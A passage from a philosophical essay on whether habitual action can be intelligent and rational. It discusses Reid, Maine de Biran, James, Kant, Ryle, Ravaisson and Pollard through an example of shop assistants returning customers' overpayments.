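Good motives are also not enough to make someone act well. Jimenez argues in her earlier article that good habits give people the right ends, while experience teaches them to recognise particular situations and find the right means. Ruth may want every customer to get what he is owed and still not feel that she is holding two banknotes instead of one. She will learn to notice this by working at the till, and so will Colin, whatever he cares about.

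Hampson (2022), in *The learner's motivation and the structure of habituation in Aristotle*, denies that learners must start with virtuous motives. She thinks this demand hides Aristotle's insight that doing virtuous acts lets people discover something and can change what motivates them. She also stresses that a person who performs an act has a perspective on it that an observer lacks. Suppose Colin runs after an old man who has left his wallet on the counter. He does it because the camera is on, but is surprised to find that he is glad he caught the man. He could have watched Ruth do the same thing every day without discovering this.

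This reading is the most hopeful for Colin, and probably the most realistic about how people begin. But the colleague who returns money to protect his wages has done so for years without discovering the worth of these acts, so doing them can reveal it to some people but not everyone. Vigani's point about attention may explain the difference, since someone watching the camera is unlikely to notice the customer's face.

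Only the old mechanical view equates habituation with conditioning. The trainees have given the same response to the same cue under the same manager, so on that view they should have the same habit, and Ruth's sense of fairness makes no difference to it. Harley's account is the next closest because it keeps reason out of the process, though Harley's learners do acquire a rough idea of what is noble, and a dog conditioned to respond to a bell acquires no such idea. Curzer's learners start with something close to conditioning when they act from fear of punishment, but they leave it behind when they become ashamed, because shame involves a view of what one has done. Carron also keeps reason out, but he thinks practice changes how the customer's money looks to the trainee, which conditioning need not do.

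If the manager moved both trainees to the charity stall, where nobody counts the takings, on the mechanical view we would have no reason to expect them to behave differently from each other. On most of the other readings, we would expect Ruth to hand back the extra twenty and Colin to be tempted. Hampson would add that Colin may have changed by then.

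## Why have philosophers held that habit is mere mechanism?

Few scholars now read Aristotle's habituation as mindless drill. But many modern philosophers have thought that even a thoughtfully acquired habit is mindless once someone has it. On their view, Ruth may have learned to return overpayments out of concern for her customers, but after twenty years the feel of two notes stuck together simply sets her hand moving.

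Philosophers who hold this view rely on three features of habit: people act from it without noticing, it depends on changes in the nervous system, and it tends to produce the same behaviour each time. Writers often treat these features as one, although they support different conclusions. A pianist's playing depends on changes in her nervous system, for instance, but she may attend closely to every bar.

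### Acting without awareness

The Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid, in *The Principles of Action* (1788), sorts whatever moves us to act into rational, animal and mechanical principles. Only human beings have rational principles. We share animal principles, such as appetites, with other animals. The mechanical principles are instinct and habit, which need no attention, deliberation or will. Reid doubts that we will ever know what causes either of them, so he does not claim that anyone has found the mechanism.

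Reid's model of instinct is a newborn baby at the breast, which uses about thirty pairs of muscles in the right order without knowing what it is doing, and will suck a finger or a twig just as readily. He holds that habit differs from instinct only in origin, since we acquire habits and are born with instincts. He sets aside habits that merely make an action easier, which he thinks may be all that Aristotle meant in calling the virtues habits. A habit in Reid's sense also pushes us to act. Holding back takes effort, but going ahead often takes no act of will, so the habit carries us along "as by a stream in swimming".

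In *The Will*, the preceding essay, Reid argues that nobody can will something without some conception of it. If the shop assistant returns the note without any thought of returning it, she does not will to return it. In moral matters we credit people only with what they willed, so her act is not honest, just as a baby's sucking is not prudent. As Wright (2011) explains in *Ideas of Habit and Custom in Early Modern Philosophy*, Reid accordingly distinguishes a benevolent temper, which may come from nature or habit, from the virtue of benevolence, which is a fixed resolution to do good from duty.

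Reid's discussion of bees suggests that the assistant's conduct could be mechanical however intelligent it is. Bees build with hexagons, which are the strongest and most convenient of the three regular shapes that fit together without gaps, yet they do not know geometry. Reid compares them to a child who knows nothing of music but produces a good tune by turning the handle of an organ. The art belongs to the man who made the organ. In the same way, if a manager has drilled an assistant to return every surplus note, whatever fairness the routine has may be due to the manager.

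It matters, though, that Ruth helped to make her own organ. Hume, whom Wright quotes, observed that we tend to continue what we have often done from some motive "mechanically, without recalling, on every occasion, the reflections which first determined us". He was explaining why people condemn injustice without thinking of the harm it does. On his account, the habit is mechanical but began with reflection. Reid could accept this and still say that someone who has built an organ is only turning a handle when she plays it.

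The argument does show that people can act from habit without attending to what they do. It is much less clear that they act without thought or will, and Reid's favourite example is evidence against him. He credits habit when a good speaker finds the right words among thousands and arranges them by the rules of grammar, logic and rhetoric without thinking of the rules. But the words fit what the speaker means to say, which he may never have said before, so his intention must somehow guide his habits. Reid also recognises "mixed" actions, which people can control by will but usually perform without willing them. Since he thinks we can resist a habit if we try, he could have classed habitual actions as mixed.

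Some physiologists of the period drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts. William Porterfield argued in the 1730s that children move both eyes together because they find it useful, and that the movement remains voluntary after habit has made it unconscious. Claude Perrault had already said the same of digestion and the heartbeat in 1680. Their view shows that "unconscious" need not imply "involuntary", but they used "voluntary" so broadly that it meant very little, since nobody can decide to stop her heart as the assistant can decide to stop her hand.

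In his 1802 essay on the influence of habit on thinking, the French philosopher Maine de Biran went further than Reid, claiming that habit prevents thought. Sandreschi de Robertis (2025), in *Habit and Automatism*, quotes his description of habits as "tics". A person can change a tic only by thinking about it, but the automatic action happens before the thought can occur. Biran explains this by what became known as the double law of habit, and says that repetition finally leaves the person acting in a kind of "self-forgetfulness". For example, if the assistant once felt a twinge when a customer overpaid, after a thousand overpayments the assistant would feel no twinge and would act faster.

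Biran's remedy was to repeat with intention what one has been doing from habit. That would be useless advice if habit shut out thought altogether. A weaker feeling also does not always mean a poorer grasp of the situation. The English bishop Joseph Butler described the same pair of effects in 1736 and thought they improved people. According to Butler, someone who often helps the poor feels less pity than she did at first but becomes better at finding out why a person is destitute and at doing something about it. Ravaisson, too, accepted the double law and denied that intelligence disappears along with awareness.

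### Paths in the nervous system

Reid declined to guess at the cause of habit, but others had already done so. In 1674 Nicolas Malebranche, a French follower of Descartes, suggested that "animal spirits", a fine fluid then believed to flow through the nerves, open pathways in the brain and pass along them more easily each time. This would explain why our fingers are slow when we first take up an instrument. John Locke borrowed the idea, with some doubts, to explain how an organist can play a familiar tune without paying attention.

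In the nineteenth century physiologists replaced the animal spirits with something they could investigate. They showed that a stimulus can produce a movement through the nerves without involving the parts of the brain on which consciousness depends. This circuit, the reflex arc, offered an obvious model for habit. By 1883 the French psychologist Théodule Ribot was placing habits alongside reflexes on the lowest level of human activity, and Sandreschi de Robertis notes that Ribot used "habits" and "automatic actions" as synonyms.

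William James gave the best-known account of this kind in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He thought nervous tissue is plastic, so a current that passes through it leaves a path that later currents follow more easily. Someone learning a series of movements has to guide each one by thought. Once she has the habit, the sensation produced by one movement sets off the next, and she needs her will only at the start. In the assistant's case, the feel of the double note would set off the peeling, the feel of the loose note would set off the handing over, and she could talk about the weather throughout.

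James also answered a point that Reid had thought decisive, that nothing like habit is found in lifeless things. A clock, on Reid's view, does not run better after years of running, and a stone loses none of its weight however long it is held up. James quotes the French philosopher Léon Dumont, who pointed out that a lock turns more smoothly after some use and that a coat comes to fit the person who wears it. If ordinary matter can acquire ways of behaving, we may not need to mention a mind to explain why a person does.

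If physiologists could trace every step from the touch of the banknotes to the movement of the assistant's hand, their account would not have to mention that the money belongs to the customer. This can make it seem that the customer's ownership of the money, which was supposed to be the assistant's reason, plays no part in explaining her action.

If that inference were sound, it would also apply to deliberation. When someone spends ten minutes deciding whether to hand in a wallet she has found, something happens in her nervous system too, and a complete account of it need not mention who owns the wallet. Locke himself applied his explanation to habits of thinking and choosing as well as to habits of movement. So anyone who believes that physiology leaves no room for reasons has to say so about all action, and cannot use physiology to show that habitual action is less rational than deliberate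 action.

A more careful defender of the argument can accept that deliberation has a physiological basis but say that habit has the wrong kind, a short circuit that bypasses whatever in us takes account of reasons. This is plainly true of the knee-jerk reflex. But then a physiological explanation of habit is not enough to show that it is mere mechanism. The defender must also show that the circuits behind habits are cut off in this way, and James himself did not think they were cut off completely. He says that we usually ignore the sensations that guide a habitual movement, but that they catch our attention at once if something goes wrong.

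### Doing the same thing every time

Kant thinks habit reduces our freedom of mind because it is a kind of compulsion. In the *Anthropology*, he defines it as an inner physical necessitation to go on behaving as we have so far, and says that it "deprives even good actions of their moral value". He concludes that, as a rule, all habits are objectionable.

Kant objects to only some of what people gain through practice. Valpione, in *The Vital Habit in Kant's Philosophy*, distinguishes several things that English translators tend to group together. An athlete who trains gains *promptitudo*, or facility, which she can use or not as she chooses. If she comes to feel that she must repeat the exercise for its own sake rather than to improve her results, practice has begun to shape her will. Kant's harshest remarks concern *assuetudo*, where the will hardly matters any more. His example is a lawyer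 who cannot speak in public without touching a piece of string.

If the assistant returned notes the way the lawyer touches his string, she would deserve no credit for it. But the lawyer is an extreme case, and by Pollard's distinction between habit and compulsion, he may not be acting from habit at all. Valpione also argues that Kant is less of a mechanist than he seems, since Kant treats habit as a desire to repeat something, which only a living being can have, and even recommends some habits for health.

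Sameness is not a fault in itself. The assistant gives the extra note back every time because it always belongs to somebody else. If her conduct varied more, she would be less honest. Kant could agree, since a person who acts from duty will also be consistent. But he needs to show that habitual consistency comes from inner pressure and could not come from anything better, which the example of the string does not show.

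In *The Concept of Mind*, Ryle (1949) gives a version of the argument that is harder to dismiss, because he did not think that intelligent action requires prior deliberation. Refuting that idea was one of his main aims, so he would not fault the assistant for failing to reflect. His objection to habit is that each "merely habitual" performance is a replica of the one before, whereas someone acting intelligently learns from each performance and modifies the next. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind may not deliberate over each step, but he is ready for surprises and corrects himself when he slips.

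Ryle's view that habits come from drill rests on a contrast between drill and training. Drill teaches by imposed repetition, as when a recruit learns to slope arms by going through the same motions many times. Training develops the pupil's own judgement through criticism and example, and a soldier needs training to become a good shot or to read a map.

Ryle's distinction between drill and training usefully separates the two assistants. The colleague with the docked pay was drilled. Ruth's education, if it resembled the way parents teach a child to say "thank you", was training, since she had to work out for herself what each situation called for. But Ryle would then have to deny that she acquired a habit, even though she learned by repetition and acts without deliberating. He is free to use the word that way. On the wider definition, both drill and training can produce habits, and his contrast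 shows that some habits are blind.

Drill and training are also hard to keep apart. A blog post, *Ryle's Error* (2012), points to a tension between Ryle's remark that training involves plenty of "sheer drill" and his claim that drill dispenses with intelligence. Ryle can fairly reply that training includes drill without consisting of it, but then a drilled response can have a place in an intelligent performance. An accountant who learned her multiplication tables by chanting them still uses them intelligently when she notices that a bill is wrong.

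Everyday evidence is mixed on whether habits are as rigid as Ryle supposed. Darwin wrote in *On the Origin of Species* (1859) that people often perform habitual actions unconsciously and sometimes against their conscious will, but that "they may be modified by the will or reason". The laboratory evidence is also mixed.

### Habit in place of a motive

In the late 1950s the psychologist N. S. Sutherland and the philosopher R. S. Peters concluded that explaining an act by habit rules out explaining it by a motive. Ordinary conversation gives this view some support. If a man turns on the radio whenever he comes home, and his wife asks whether he wants to hear the news, he may answer that he does it from habit, meaning that there is nothing in particular he wants to hear.

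But people do not always use the phrase to deny a motive. A man who brushes his teeth every night from habit also does it to keep them healthy. Sutherland and Peters could say that his concern for his teeth explains why he formed the habit, but only the habit explains why he is brushing tonight. Whether that is right depends on what he would do if he lost this motive for brushing. Suppose his dentist tells him to leave a sore gum alone for a week. If he stops brushing, his concern for his teeth still influences what he does. If he keeps brushing every night even though he remembers the warning, habit has replaced his motive.

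## How did Ravaisson think an action could leave conscious control and stay intelligent?

Félix Ravaisson thought that a motive can keep guiding an action after the person has stopped thinking about it. On his view, a man who brushes his teeth from habit still aims to keep them healthy, because that aim has passed into the movement of his hand. Ravaisson argued for this in *De l'habitude* (1838), a short thesis that Clare Carlisle and Mark Sinclair translated in 2008 as *Of Habit*.

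Ravaisson defines a habit as a disposition towards a change, produced by the continuation or repetition of that same change. His sense of the word is wider than the ordinary one and covers getting used to a smell as well as learning to swim. Repetition is not necessary, since a person can also get used to a noise that never stops. The disposition outlasts the change that produced it, so a swimmer is still disposed to swim when she is nowhere near water.

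### One law with two halves

Ravaisson took the double law of habit from Maine de Biran and the anatomist Xavier Bichat. Historians usually trace it to Joseph Butler. Piazza (2025) argues in *Rethinking the Double Law of Habit with Maine de Biran* that Biran's version is richer than people have recognised, and Sandreschi de Robertis agrees that Biran had already stated the law in full. But Biran described habit as "automatism", a word Ravaisson never uses in his thesis.

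Ravaisson's example of how repetition weakens what we undergo is a steady rocking or monotonous noise, which sends people, especially children, to sleep. When the noise stops, the child wakes up. He explains this with Aristotle's principle that like does not act on like, so we sense only what differs from the present state of our senses. Warm water, for instance, hardly feels warm to a warm hand. As the noise continues, the child's hearing settles into the state the noise produces, so the contrast fades and the sensation fades with it. Silence restores the contrast, which wakes the child.

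Learning a piece of music shows the other half of the law. At first the pianist has to look for each key, and her fingers resist. With practice the effort and fatigue fade, and her playing becomes quicker and more certain. She also enjoys it more, whereas pleasures that people merely receive tend to wear off. Eventually her hands start on the piece when she sits down, before she has decided to play it.

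According to Ravaisson, someone who drinks spirits for pleasure gradually loses the ability to taste them, while someone who tastes them to know their flavours becomes more discriminating. The taster actively compares and judges, and repetition improves these skills.

Ravaisson is most interested in the fact that, in both halves, an inclination grows while awareness or effort declines. The child who no longer hears the noise has come to need it, and the pianist who no longer has to try has become inclined to play.

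### Why neither the body nor the attention seemed to explain it

Ravaisson considers two rival explanations of habit. One came from the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet, who suggested that repetition alters the fibres of the nerves. Ravaisson concedes that a change in the organs might explain why sensations fade and movements get easier, though anatomists had not found one. But he denies that such a change could explain the inclination. If the child's ears had simply become less sensitive, she would not miss the noise when it stopped.

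The other explanation appeals to the mind. The Scottish philosopher Dugald Stewart held that acts of thought and will still guide habitual movements, but follow one another so fast that we forget them. Ravaisson asks how such theories can explain why we come to need a sensation more as it fades, if it fades because our attention has wandered from it. He also asks about movement. If the pianist's playing improves because her mind understands the piece better and her will directs her fingers more precisely, why does she become less conscious of directing them?

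Stewart can answer the second question, since on his theory the pianist consciously directs her fingers and immediately forgets doing so. Evidence against this is hard to imagine, because nobody could remember the missing thoughts. That is a reason to distrust the theory, but it doesn't refute it. Ravaisson's question about need is a stronger objection, because forgetting a thought would not make anyone miss a noise when it stops.

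Ravaisson concludes from the failure of both theories that habit develops an "obscure activity" in the parts of us that were passive at first, such as the child's hearing and the pianist's resisting fingers. This activity is neither a mechanical change nor a decision. It weakens sensation by preparing the senses for what is coming, and makes movement easier by preparing the limbs.

A modern physiologist would challenge the claim that no bodily change could explain an inclination. The body's adjustment to caffeine largely explains why people who drink coffee every day notice its effect less and get a headache without it. An adjustment that cancels a regular disturbance causes a disturbance of its own when the regular one is missing. Ravaisson's explanation of the sleeping child has the same structure, so a physiologist could accept it and add what the adjustment consists of.

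Several writers have compared Ravaisson's view with research on neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to change with use. Gaitán and Castresana (2014), in *On habit and the mind-body problem*, presented him to neuroscientists as having found in habit a key to the relation between mind and body. Sinclair also assesses Ravaisson's argument against this research in *Obscure Activity*, a chapter on the double law. Del Nido (2017), in *Just like Nature*, points out that exercising a neural circuit makes its connections conduct signals more efficiently, which would explain why the action needs less effort and attention. He is willing to give up Ravaisson's metaphysics and base habit on such processes, but he thinks we should keep the language of desire because it captures the goals of habitual action and how it feels to want to do the usual thing.

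Del Nido's compromise seems right, but it means giving up Ravaisson's argument that physical explanations must fail, which relied partly on what anatomists did not know in 1838. His description of habit as an inclination still holds, because explaining an inclination physiologically does not show that it doesn't exist. Ravaisson argues separately that the inclination is intelligent.

### How a goal enters a movement

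Ravaisson argues that once a movement has become habitual, it still tends towards the end the person originally willed. As far as we can follow the change in ourselves, an inclination gradually replaces the decision and always aims at the same end. He holds that any tendency towards an end implies intelligence, so a movement can leave the control of will and reflection and still be intelligent.

In *Siris*, the Irish philosopher George Berkeley describes a musician whose fingers play without his attention. Berkeley reasoned that if the movements do not come from the musician, they must come from some other active intelligence, perhaps the one that governs bees and spiders and moves the limbs of sleepwalkers. Ravaisson quotes this passage in a footnote and rejects its reasoning in his text. He holds that the force that directed the musician's fingers during learning still directs them when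 the musician plays without attention.

Ravaisson thought that habit changes the relation between a movement and its goal. Someone who reflects has the goal in mind as something that does not exist yet, and works out how to reach it. Del Nido illustrates this with a new teacher, for whom being a teacher is at first an idea she has to live up to. She has to think about how to plan a lesson or quieten a class. After some years she does these things without consulting the idea, and it shows in her bearing and voice. Ravaisson says that the distance between the movement and its goal shrinks until they merge. He describes habit as more and more a "substantial idea", meaning an idea that exists as a way of moving, and locates it in the organs that do the moving.

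One piece of evidence for this is that a goal can remain in the limbs when it is no longer wanted. People whose hands are used to heavy work write less firmly than others. Ravaisson explains that they have acquired an idea of action they cannot get rid of, so they use too much force whenever a task needs less than usual. If they had only become stronger, they could presumably choose to press lightly.

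Del Nido compares this with the work of Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who described how beginners follow rules while experts simply see what a situation requires. Both philosophers allow for intelligent action without deliberation. But Dreyfus describes an ability, which someone can have without wanting to use it. Ravaisson's pianist is also drawn to the piano and feels uncomfortable without it.

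Ravaisson traces the intelligence in a habit to the person's own earlier thinking and willing. This gives him an answer to Reid, who compared intelligent-looking habits to a child turning the handle of an organ. If Ruth's habit of returning overpayments grew out of her own concern for her customers, the intelligence in it is hers. But Ravaisson says much less about how an idea could come to exist in a hand. He explains in some detail why a child stops hearing a noise, but gives no comparable explanation of how a pianist's fingers find the right keys.

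His principle that every tendency towards an end implies intelligence is also too broad, since it would attribute intelligence to a sunflower turning towards the light. Ravaisson would accept this, because he finds faint traces of thought in plants and even in crystals. But if a crystal has some intelligence, then finding some in Ruth's hand tells us little about whether she acts rationally. The argument that she does has to depend on his other claim, that the end was hers and is still the end of her movement.

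Ravaisson says only that the movement keeps the goal that the will proposed, and it is not obvious which goal that is. When they formed their habits, Ruth and Colin both wanted to put the note in the customer's hand, she because the money was his and he because of the camera. They now have the same habit if only this immediate goal merged with the movement, but different habits if their further goals merged with it too. Ravaisson's claim that goal and movement become indistinguishable makes the difficulty worse, because someone who gives back a note for a reason has a goal beyond giving it back.

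### Tics, drink and other bad habits

Ravaisson did not think habits are always good for us. He mentions that people can get used to violent poisons, and that unhealthy food and air can become necessary for a person's health. Heavy drinkers need alcohol even though they can no longer taste it.

Ravaisson does not credit the drinker's craving with much intelligence either. He calls the desire that replaces a fading sensation a "blind tendency", as much passive as active. This makes sense, because his argument for intelligence depends on a goal that someone once willed, and nobody has to will anything to get used to a drug or a noise. The same kind of obscure activity may underlie both halves of the double law, but the argument that it is intelligent applies only to habits of action, so the two halves have less in common than he suggests.

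Some habits of action are also pointless. Ravaisson says that movements that were once more or less voluntary can degenerate into the convulsive movements we call tics, and that some inclinations escape the will entirely and do not return to it. Kant's lawyer may at first have touched his piece of string to steady his nerves. The habit keeps a goal if it still steadies them, but otherwise his hand tends only towards the string. Del Nido reads the tic as a kind of addiction, in which a preference has grown so strong that the person repeats the act whatever the circumstances. He accepts that such actions are no longer fully intelligent.

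Ravaisson can therefore explain bad habits by the same process as good ones, but he cannot use that process to show that a habit is intelligent. He needs a further test to distinguish the pianist from the lawyer, such as whether the movement still adjusts to the goal when circumstances change. He does not offer one, although his phrase about movement approaching the necessity of instinct suggests that he thought the difference was one of degree.

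### Knowing habit from the inside

Hume and Reid thought that we know habit only by its effects. We see that people tend to repeat what they have done, but we do not know the force that makes them do it. Sinclair (2011), in *Ravaisson and the force of habit*, reads Ravaisson's thesis as a reply to this scepticism. On this reading, Ravaisson holds that we experience the force itself, as a tendency or inclination, as well as its effects.

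Ravaisson argues that we see the rest of nature only from outside. When we watch a plant grow, we see what it does and have to guess at the power behind it. In our own case, the one who acts is also aware of acting, which Ravaisson compares to a play whose author, actor and spectator are the same person. A British driver in Calais can feel the pull to the left even while he keeps to the right, without inferring it from having driven on the wrong side.

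Hume could reply that the pull is just another event that people regularly feel before they drift to the left. He had argued that even when we move our limbs at will, we find no power in ourselves and observe only that the limbs move when we want them to. Sinclair accepts that Ravaisson's reply ultimately depends on his conception of being, so someone who does not share that conception has less reason to accept the reply.

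Ravaisson's account faces a difficulty because, by his own law, habit makes us less conscious of what we do. The stronger a habit of action is, the less of it we seem able to observe from inside. He answers that consciousness fades gradually. We can follow an action from full deliberation down to near-unawareness, and if we stop practicing for a while, the movement gradually returns to conscious control. A pianist who hasn't played for a year has to think about her fingers again. He says the limit between will and inclination is everywhere and nowhere, so he sees no point at which one kind of cause could have replaced another.

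Ravaisson places habit on a scale between will and instinct. Instinct differs from habit only in degree, as it is less reflective, harder to resist and less prone to error. Habit keeps getting closer to instinct but perhaps never reaches it, like a mathematical series that converges on its limit. He thinks we can learn what nature is like by watching habit descend from will towards nature. He concludes that a single principle, in the form of desire, runs from human freedom down to the simplest organisms.

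Ravaisson goes well beyond what we experience when he treats digestion as a faint form of will. He says that its movements are too small and too hidden for anyone ever to have willed them, whereas Perrault had claimed that digestion was once voluntary. So the experience of habit cannot directly support his view of digestion, and Ravaisson admits that the continuity of nature rests on an analogy, though he calls it the most powerful one. The analogy is weaker than he thinks. A person can forget a language so gradually that nobody can say when she lost it, but it does not follow that people who never learned it know a little.

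Interpreters disagree about how much of this metaphysics Ravaisson's account of habit requires. According to del Nido, Jeremy Dunham and Andrea Bellantone read the thesis as an attempt to prove Leibniz's theory that reality consists of mind-like units, each with its own force. Carlisle and Sinclair instead emphasise Ravaisson's break with Descartes, who had divided a free mind from a mechanical body. Sinclair argues that Ravaisson needs no hidden force behind our habits, because by force he means only the desire we experience in them. Dunham replies that we need an article Ravaisson published in 1840 to interpret the thesis. Del Nido sides mainly with Sinclair on this point, and adds that the description of habit would be worth keeping even if the metaphysics failed. That is also the safest position for anyone interested in action, since we can ask whether Ruth's habit is intelligent without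 deciding whether crystals are intelligent too.

### Virtue that stops being an effort

Ravaisson applies the double law to character. He agrees with Butler about people who often help the poor, and adds that they gain the inner joys of charity as their pity fades. Similarly, he thinks love grows through the acts by which people show it.

Ravaisson says that virtue is effortful and tiring at first. Through practice it becomes attractive and pleasant, and finally a desire that is unaware of itself and comes close to "the holiness of innocence". He thinks a person who does good from this kind of habit is better than she was when she had to try, whereas Kant would give her no moral credit.

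From this, Ravaisson concludes that the art of education is to attract people to the good through action and to fix their inclination for it, so that they acquire a second nature. He cites Aristotle here, and like Aristotle he relies on practice more than on argument. But the practice he has in mind works by attraction rather than by drill or fear. A manager who followed him would let a new trainee run after the old man to return his wallet and see his face, and would care less about the camera.

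Ravaisson does not think that practice creates the attraction from nothing. The understanding can identify an end and the will can adopt it, but only the good itself, or the idea of it, can first set a person in motion, by arousing love. He supports this with the theological idea of prevenient grace, the help God gives before anyone chooses to seek it. Without the theology, his position resembles Jimenez's view that learners must already love what is noble a little. It also leaves the same question about Colin, whose practice at the till can strengthen a love of fairness only if he already has some.

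Del Nido thinks that Ravaisson's learners advance by imitating models of good conduct, and that the ideal becomes clearer to them as they do. A trainee who has copied Ruth for a year will meet cases that Ruth never showed her, and may handle them well without consulting any rule. This would be strong evidence that her habit is intelligent, because blind repetition could not prepare her for new cases.

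### Has freedom left the habit?

In 1875 Albert Lemoine objected that an action that comes from a habit of the will can have no moral value, because it is no longer free. Henri Bergson later adopted this interpretation. Tahar, in a review of Sinclair's *Being Inclined* (2019), explains that for Bergson a person acquires a habit freely, but the resulting habit is a mechanism, the "fossilized residue of a spiritual activity". Sinclair considers this interpretation a caricature of Ravaisson. Bergson also separates free spirit from material mechanism so sharply that he cannot explain how one could turn into the other, a problem Ravaisson avoids.

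Ravaisson says that habit brings necessity, but he calls it a necessity "of attraction and desire". Sinclair argues that this is really inclination, because it comes in degrees, whereas something either must happen or need not. He finds support in Stephen Mumford and Rani Lill Anjum, contemporary philosophers who hold that a power can tend towards an effect without necessitating it, and may fail to produce it even when nothing stands in the way. Sinclair thinks they give little argument for this view, and that the experience of habit supplies the missing support.

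If Sinclair is right, Ruth's habit inclines her to return the note without compelling her. To be free, she also needs what Pollard calls intervention control, the ability to hold back for a reason. A nail-biter whose habit sometimes fails for no reason has no more control over it than one who bites his nails every evening. Ravaisson's claim that will and inclination are continuous makes such control possible, since an action that left conscious control by degrees may return to it. He does not show that it always can, and his remarks about tics imply that sometimes it cannot.

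In the twentieth century, Maurice Merleau-Ponty stayed closer to Ravaisson than Bergson had. Tahar reports that Merleau-Ponty thought the body has a spontaneity of its own, distinct from both mechanism and the reflective will. He emphasized other people more than Ravaisson did. According to del Nido, Merleau-Ponty thought that we take our gestures and ways of speaking from the society around us and keep changing them as we use them. Ruth would then owe part of her way of returning a note to every assistant she had watched do it, though it would still be her own.

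## How does Pollard argue that habitual actions are rational?

Pollard wanted to show that habitual actions are rational without relying on anything as strange as Ravaisson's claim that a goal can come to exist in a hand. He thought recent philosophers had neglected habit because of what he calls intellectualism, the tendency to treat actions we have deliberated about as the model for all rational action. From 2002 onwards he held that habitual actions can be rational, but he changed his mind about why. In his 2002 thesis he rejected the reasons theory, the view that people act rationally only when they act for reasons. In 2003 he accepted the theory but broadened what counts as a reason.

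### Control without deliberation

Pollard defines a habitual action as one that is repeated, automatic and under the agent's control. An action is repeated if the agent has often met similar circumstances, which Pollard calls the "normal circumstances" of the habit, and has usually behaved in much the same way in them, including on most recent occasions. It is automatic if she neither consciously deliberates about whether to do it nor has to try.

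Some philosophers think that every action involves trying. Jennifer Hornsby imagines a man called Brown who knots his tie each morning without reflection. One day an observer has reason to believe that Brown has eaten something that will make his hands clumsy. Brown ties the knot as easily as ever, and the observer can truthfully say that he knew Brown would try. If Brown tried that morning, he presumably tries every morning. Pollard replies that an observer who expects trouble no longer takes the circumstances to be normal, so he cannot take the action to be habitual. But the observer was wrong, and it was an ordinary morning for Brown. Pollard's better reply is that "trying" should mean the extra effort people make when they think they might fail. In that sense Brown doesn't try, and neither does Ruth when she peels two banknotes apart.

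The control Pollard has in mind is intervention control, an idea he developed from Harry Frankfurt's example of a driver who lets his car coast downhill but would steer if he had to. It consists of the capacities to notice good reasons to step in and to act on them. Pollard's example is his walk to work. If it rains he takes an umbrella, and if a crowd blocks the pavement he goes round it, but he is still exercising the habit. If a flood has closed his workplace, he should not set out. We would call someone who walked straight into the crowd negligent, even if he said he was acting from habit. A nervous tic, by contrast, is a compulsion, because the person cannot act on reasons to stop.

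John Fischer and Mark Ravizza argued in 1998 that responsibility does not depend on being able to make things go differently. In their example, Sally is driving a car with dual controls and turns right. Her instructor is happy with this, but would have forced the car to the right if she had begun to go anywhere else. Sally guides the car, although she could not have sent it in another direction, and they hold her responsible for the turn. They do not hold the instructor responsible, although the instructor could have changed the car's course. If they are right about the instructor, being able to intervene is not enough to make someone responsible, and Pollard's account fails.

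Pollard replies that Sally guides the car "carefully", which suggests that she would correct the steering if something went wrong, so guiding already involves some ability to intervene. He also argues that the instructor deserves some of the credit for a smooth turn, and that only the agent's own power to intervene can make her responsible for a habitual action, whereas an outsider who is ready to take over reduces her control. He adds that with such an outsider present, the circumstances would be too abnormal for anyone to be acting from habit.

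The last reply is weak, because a learner on her fiftieth lesson with the same instructor is in normal circumstances by Pollard's definition. His point about care is more convincing. Suppose the manager stands behind Ruth, ready to give the customer the extra note if she keeps it. The customer will get his money whatever she does, but she can still stop herself from returning the note, so she is responsible if she does return it.

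### Looking for the agent's reason

Intervention control shows that Ruth would act for a reason if she stepped in. The obvious way to show that she also acts rationally when she doesn't need to step in is to find the reason she acts on. Pollard considers philosophers' attempts to find it in the agent's mind and in the world around her.

For Davidson and his followers, a reason is a pair of mental states, a desire and a belief. Pollard denies that a habit is such a state. People believe or want *that* something be so, but nobody has a habit *that* something be so. A nail-biter may also believe that he should stop, and want to, yet keep biting. And people are usually the best authority on what they believe and want, but they may need a partner to tell them about their habits.

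Pollard argues that we can't explain how habitual actions are rational by saying that habits produce the desires on which people act. The philosopher Alvin Goldman describes often ringing one number in Yonkers and then, one day, meaning to ring another that begins in the same way. When he reaches the point where the numbers differ, he dials a 5 instead of an 8, and he explains that habit gave him a momentary want to dial 5. Pollard sees no evidence for this want apart from the theory that requires it. Even if the want did exist, it would make sense of the dialling regardless of where it came from, so we would still not know how an action can be rational *as* a habitual action.

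Pollard also doubts that reasons are mental states. In an example he takes from Arthur Collins, Joe usually drives to work over a bridge, but today he takes the ferry because the bridge is closed. We could say that he takes it because he *believes* the bridge is closed. But Joe cannot say this of himself without also claiming that the bridge is closed, and it is the state of the bridge that favours taking the ferry. Dancy and others therefore think that reasons are facts. They add that the agent must be aware of the fact when she acts and see it as favouring what she does.

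Pollard argues that habitual actions fail this requirement. His example is a woman who brushes her teeth in the morning, as she always does. She may be responding to the early hour, to being in the bathroom, or to a craving for something minty. She might accept any of these descriptions if asked, and there are many more. But her circumstances can justify her action only under some description, and her experience at the time does not single one out. As with the shop assistant, her answer afterwards does not settle which description is right.

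Pollard compares her awareness with that of someone just waking up, who is aware of the room but not attending to anything in particular. Anyone who thinks reasons are facts must therefore either credit the woman with a definite thought for which there is no evidence, or admit that her awareness is too indefinite to justify anything. There may well be good reasons for her to brush her teeth, but in Pollard's words, "we act in the dark of them".

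Pollard says the habit itself cannot be the agent's reason, even though her always doing this is also a fact about the world, because having done something before does not justify doing it again. If a lecturer has always marked essays too harshly, that is a reason to stop. Each act is also part of the habit, so the habit is not something separate to which she could be responding.

The tooth-brushing argument is strong against anyone who thinks that a reason must be part of the agent's experience. But it is easier to make about tooth-brushing than about honesty. It matters little whether the woman brushing her teeth responds to the hour or to the bathroom, but it matters whether Ruth returns a banknote because two notes were stuck together or because one of them belongs to the customer. Both facts are true, and we may not be able to tell from her experience which one she is responding to,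 but we can tell from what she does on other occasions. If she returns wallets as readily as banknotes, and keeps the money when the customer says it is a gift, then she is responding to whose money it is.

Pollard looks for evidence of reasons in what people experience and what they say afterwards, and makes little use of the fact that they notice when something is wrong. Yet his account of control depends on Ruth noticing this, which she could not do without some grasp of how things should be. He denies that she needs one, claiming that we can detect and correct for what is unusual without any conception of what we were doing. That may be true of brushing one's teeth, but it is harder to believe of Ruth, since the customer's remark that the note is a gift matters to her only because it changes whose money it is.

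Pollard's definition also leaves open whether something like deliberation occurs unconsciously. So he has shown only that we often lack evidence of reasons in habitual action, not that there are none.

### Rational unless irrational

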